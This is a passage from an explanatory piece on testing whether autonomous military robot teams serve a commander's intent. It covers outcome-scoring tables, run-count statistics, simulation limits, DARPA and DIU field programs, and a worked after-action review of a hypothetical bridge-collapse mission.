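Step 4 calls for listing the acceptable alternatives in advance because Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted three answers too generously. Giving the reports to a few lieutenants also helps. If they match the commander half the time, a machine team that does the same is performing at a human level, and the order probably needs rewriting.

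The two scores can disagree:

| | The supplies arrive | The supplies don't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **The team does what the commander wanted** | Probably a real success | Bad luck, or the commander was wrong |
| **The team does something else** | Good luck, or a better idea | Probably a real failure |

Coincidental matches are easier to find in machines than in people. Shattuck had to examine each officer's reasoning, but testers can return a robot to the moment of its decision and change the purpose. Suppose they rewrite the battalion's purpose to state that the town has plenty of water and that the main concern is keeping cars off the broken bridge. A robot that still drives to the ford wasn't going there to help the town. This test gives better evidence than the reason in the robot's log, which the software may have attached to a choice it would have made anyway.

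### How many runs it takes

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates of two versions of the record. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. If the weaker version succeeds half the time, that gives:

| Success rate of the better version | Runs needed for each version |
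|---|---|
| 90% | 17 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 70% | 91 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,562 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. An experiment the size of Shattuck's, with 32 independent episodes for each version, could reliably detect a rise from 34 percent to about 67 percent, but would often miss a smaller one.

The bridge collapse should produce a large difference between the teams. If a team given only its tasks hardly ever saves the delivery and a team also given both purposes saves it half the time, about 20 runs of each should be enough. The false alarms will need far more runs, because they may cause only a small rise in needless trips.

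The formula assumes independent runs, but even a thousand runs of one collapse show only how the team handles that collapse. Suppose the testers run each scenario ten times, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2. They then need 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8 times as many runs, so 91 becomes about 255. They can offset some of this increase by testing every version on the same scenarios and comparing the results scenario by scenario.

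Forbidden actions need a different calculation. If no truck enters an untested ford in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the chance of sending a truck into the river could still be about 3 percent per run, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 clean runs.

Only simulation can provide this many runs, but simpler simulators may leave out what is being tested. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a control system for robot swarms with two kinds of simulator. The detailed one runs the same code as the real robots but could handle only about ten on one computer. The simple one handles more than 100 and can run faster than real time, but it replaces the robots' own software with rough imitations of their behavior.

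For the bridge test, the testers can simplify the motors and the weather, but they must use the real software for choosing the plan, which is feasible with three robots. They should also run a few trials outdoors, because a simulator may give the drone the bridge's status as data, while a real drone has to recognize from a moving camera over a grey river that the bridge is gone.

### What field programs have measured

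The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, has tested machine teams in the field for years. Its program Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) dealt with aircraft that lose contact with their operators. Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission.

In a three-week series of tests in Arizona, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft searched for targets and simulated attacks on them without satellite navigation or a link to their commander. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" when communications failed. The announcement doesn't show that the tests covered nested intent, because it describes aircraft pursuing the objectives a commander had given them and mentions no case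 in which those objectives stopped making sense.

The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. DARPA (2019) describes four runs, in which the testers added virtual threats and targets to see how well the aircraft could complete their objectives. It reports success but gives no success rate. Four runs are too few to estimate one precisely, since even four successes would be compatible with a true rate of 47 percent.

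Another DARPA program, Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), ran from 2017 to 2021 and developed technology to let future small infantry units use large teams of robots in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) says the goal was a set of tactics for carrying out a swarm commander's intent. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell, more than 300 machines from two teams of developers searched a mock town for printed codes that stood for clues, hazards and a high-value target.

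Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the workload of two people who commanded one of these swarms. Both had helped develop the system, and they took turns directing it in virtual reality. Software estimated their workload using sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual part of the estimate came from a model.

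Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 workload estimates were in the overload range. The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while a commander was trying to issue orders over a failing mobile network. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can direct 100 robots on realistic missions and state that the commanders completed theirs, but the study's only objective measurements were of workload.

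Some of the exercise's goals were closer to measures of performance, or even of activity, because a swarm could meet them without finding anything. On the day distinguished visitors came, the team's stated objectives were to put every working vehicle in the launch area, send them all out at once, and keep up a high tempo for half an hour. In the last joint session, DARPA wanted to deploy its largest swarm ever.

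Software that assigns tasks also has to account for their purpose, as one incident shows. The system could automatically choose vehicles for a task from both real and simulated drones, based on their equipment and position. A commander was ordered to launch only simulated drones, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew near the real ones. He couldn't trust the software to exclude the real drones, so he had to pick the vehicles by hand, and he later described such periods as being "red lined". The software did its job as defined, but nobody had given it the reason for preferring one drone to another.

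The Pentagon's current program is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched it in January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) calls for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Companies work through a series of short stages and drop out if they fail to complete one.

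Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the group, wants people to command in plain language that conveys "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". This is close to a good intent statement, and measures of effectiveness track effects. The sample orders are more modest. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes an order for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order contains a task and an exception but no reason for holding the position, so software could follow it perfectly without representing any purpose.

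The same guidance requires the software to work over an unreliable link and to show operators when they are out of contact, so that they don't think they have control when they don't. Testers could score the second requirement by asking operators during a run which machines they can still reach and comparing their answers with the radio log.

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which summarizes the department's 19 November announcement of progress, reports that the evaluation focused on how easily operators could "task, manage and understand" different vehicles. An officer involved in the program says its aims include lower workload and faster response. The department will publish the results when the competition ends.

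The public accounts of CODE, OFFSET and the Orchestrator cover completed missions, workload and ease of control, but none reports a score for how well the team served the purpose behind the mission. This is understandable, because DARPA first had to find out whether aircraft could cooperate without a radio link and whether one person could handle a hundred robots. Measuring this would take little extra work. In the mock town, for example, the organizers could have planted a clue that the target had already left and recorded which robots kept searching the building.

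### Tracing each change after a mission

Real missions are too few and too varied for the statistics above, but the operator can learn a lot from each one by reviewing its changes of plan. For every change, the log should record the time, the information the machine had, the main alternative it rejected, and the stated purpose of the change. The reviewer then asks whether that purpose was still open, whether the change made achieving it more likely given the information the machine had or could have obtained, and whether the machine was authorized to make the change.

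Suppose the bridge collapses at 16:30, the drone notices at 16:33, and the team's log shows these changes:

| Time | Change | Purpose claimed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The drone flies lower because of fog | Company's | Sound, because the bridge is still standing |
| 16:45 | The wheeled robot leaves for the ford after 12 minutes without an answer | Battalion's | Sound, and within its authority |
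| 17:20 | The drone moves behind a ridge for a better view of the north road | Company's | Drift, because that purpose closed at 16:30 and the move cuts off the wheeled robot's radio |

The wheeled robot finishes testing the ford at 17:45, just as the convoy reaches the bridge, but its message doesn't get through until the drone comes back at 17:55. The convoy sets off ten minutes late and reaches the town at 19:10, twenty minutes before the deadline. Every crate arrives in time, so the measure of effectiveness is perfect and the fault would go unnoticed without the review. If the drone had stayed behind the ridge until after 18:15, the supplies would have been late.

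The drone made this mistake because the software left the old link in place when the bridge fell, instead of linking the drone's task to the battalion's purpose. The drone's camera and flying didn't cause it. The operator should correct the linking step, because a rule against flying behind ridges would prevent only this version of the mistake.

A list of changes omits those a machine should have made but didn't. The reviewer therefore also needs a list of every moment when an assumption failed or a purpose closed, and should check what each robot did next. Here the drone has no entry between 16:33, when it detected that the bridge was gone, and 17:20. The trouble started at the beginning of that gap, 47 minutes before anyone could have seen it in the robot's movements.

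The commander should take part, since the reviewer may be wrong about what the commander wanted. Shattuck's experiment also works as a training exercise for officers. The battalion's executive officer films the commander reasoning aloud about a surprise, films the subordinates doing the same, and plays the recordings to them together. For a machine team, the commander's recording can be compared with the robots' log. If the commander says at 16:33 that the drone should now focus only on the town, but the log still contains "so that the convoy can cross by 18:00", the commander and reviewer know which sentence to fix.
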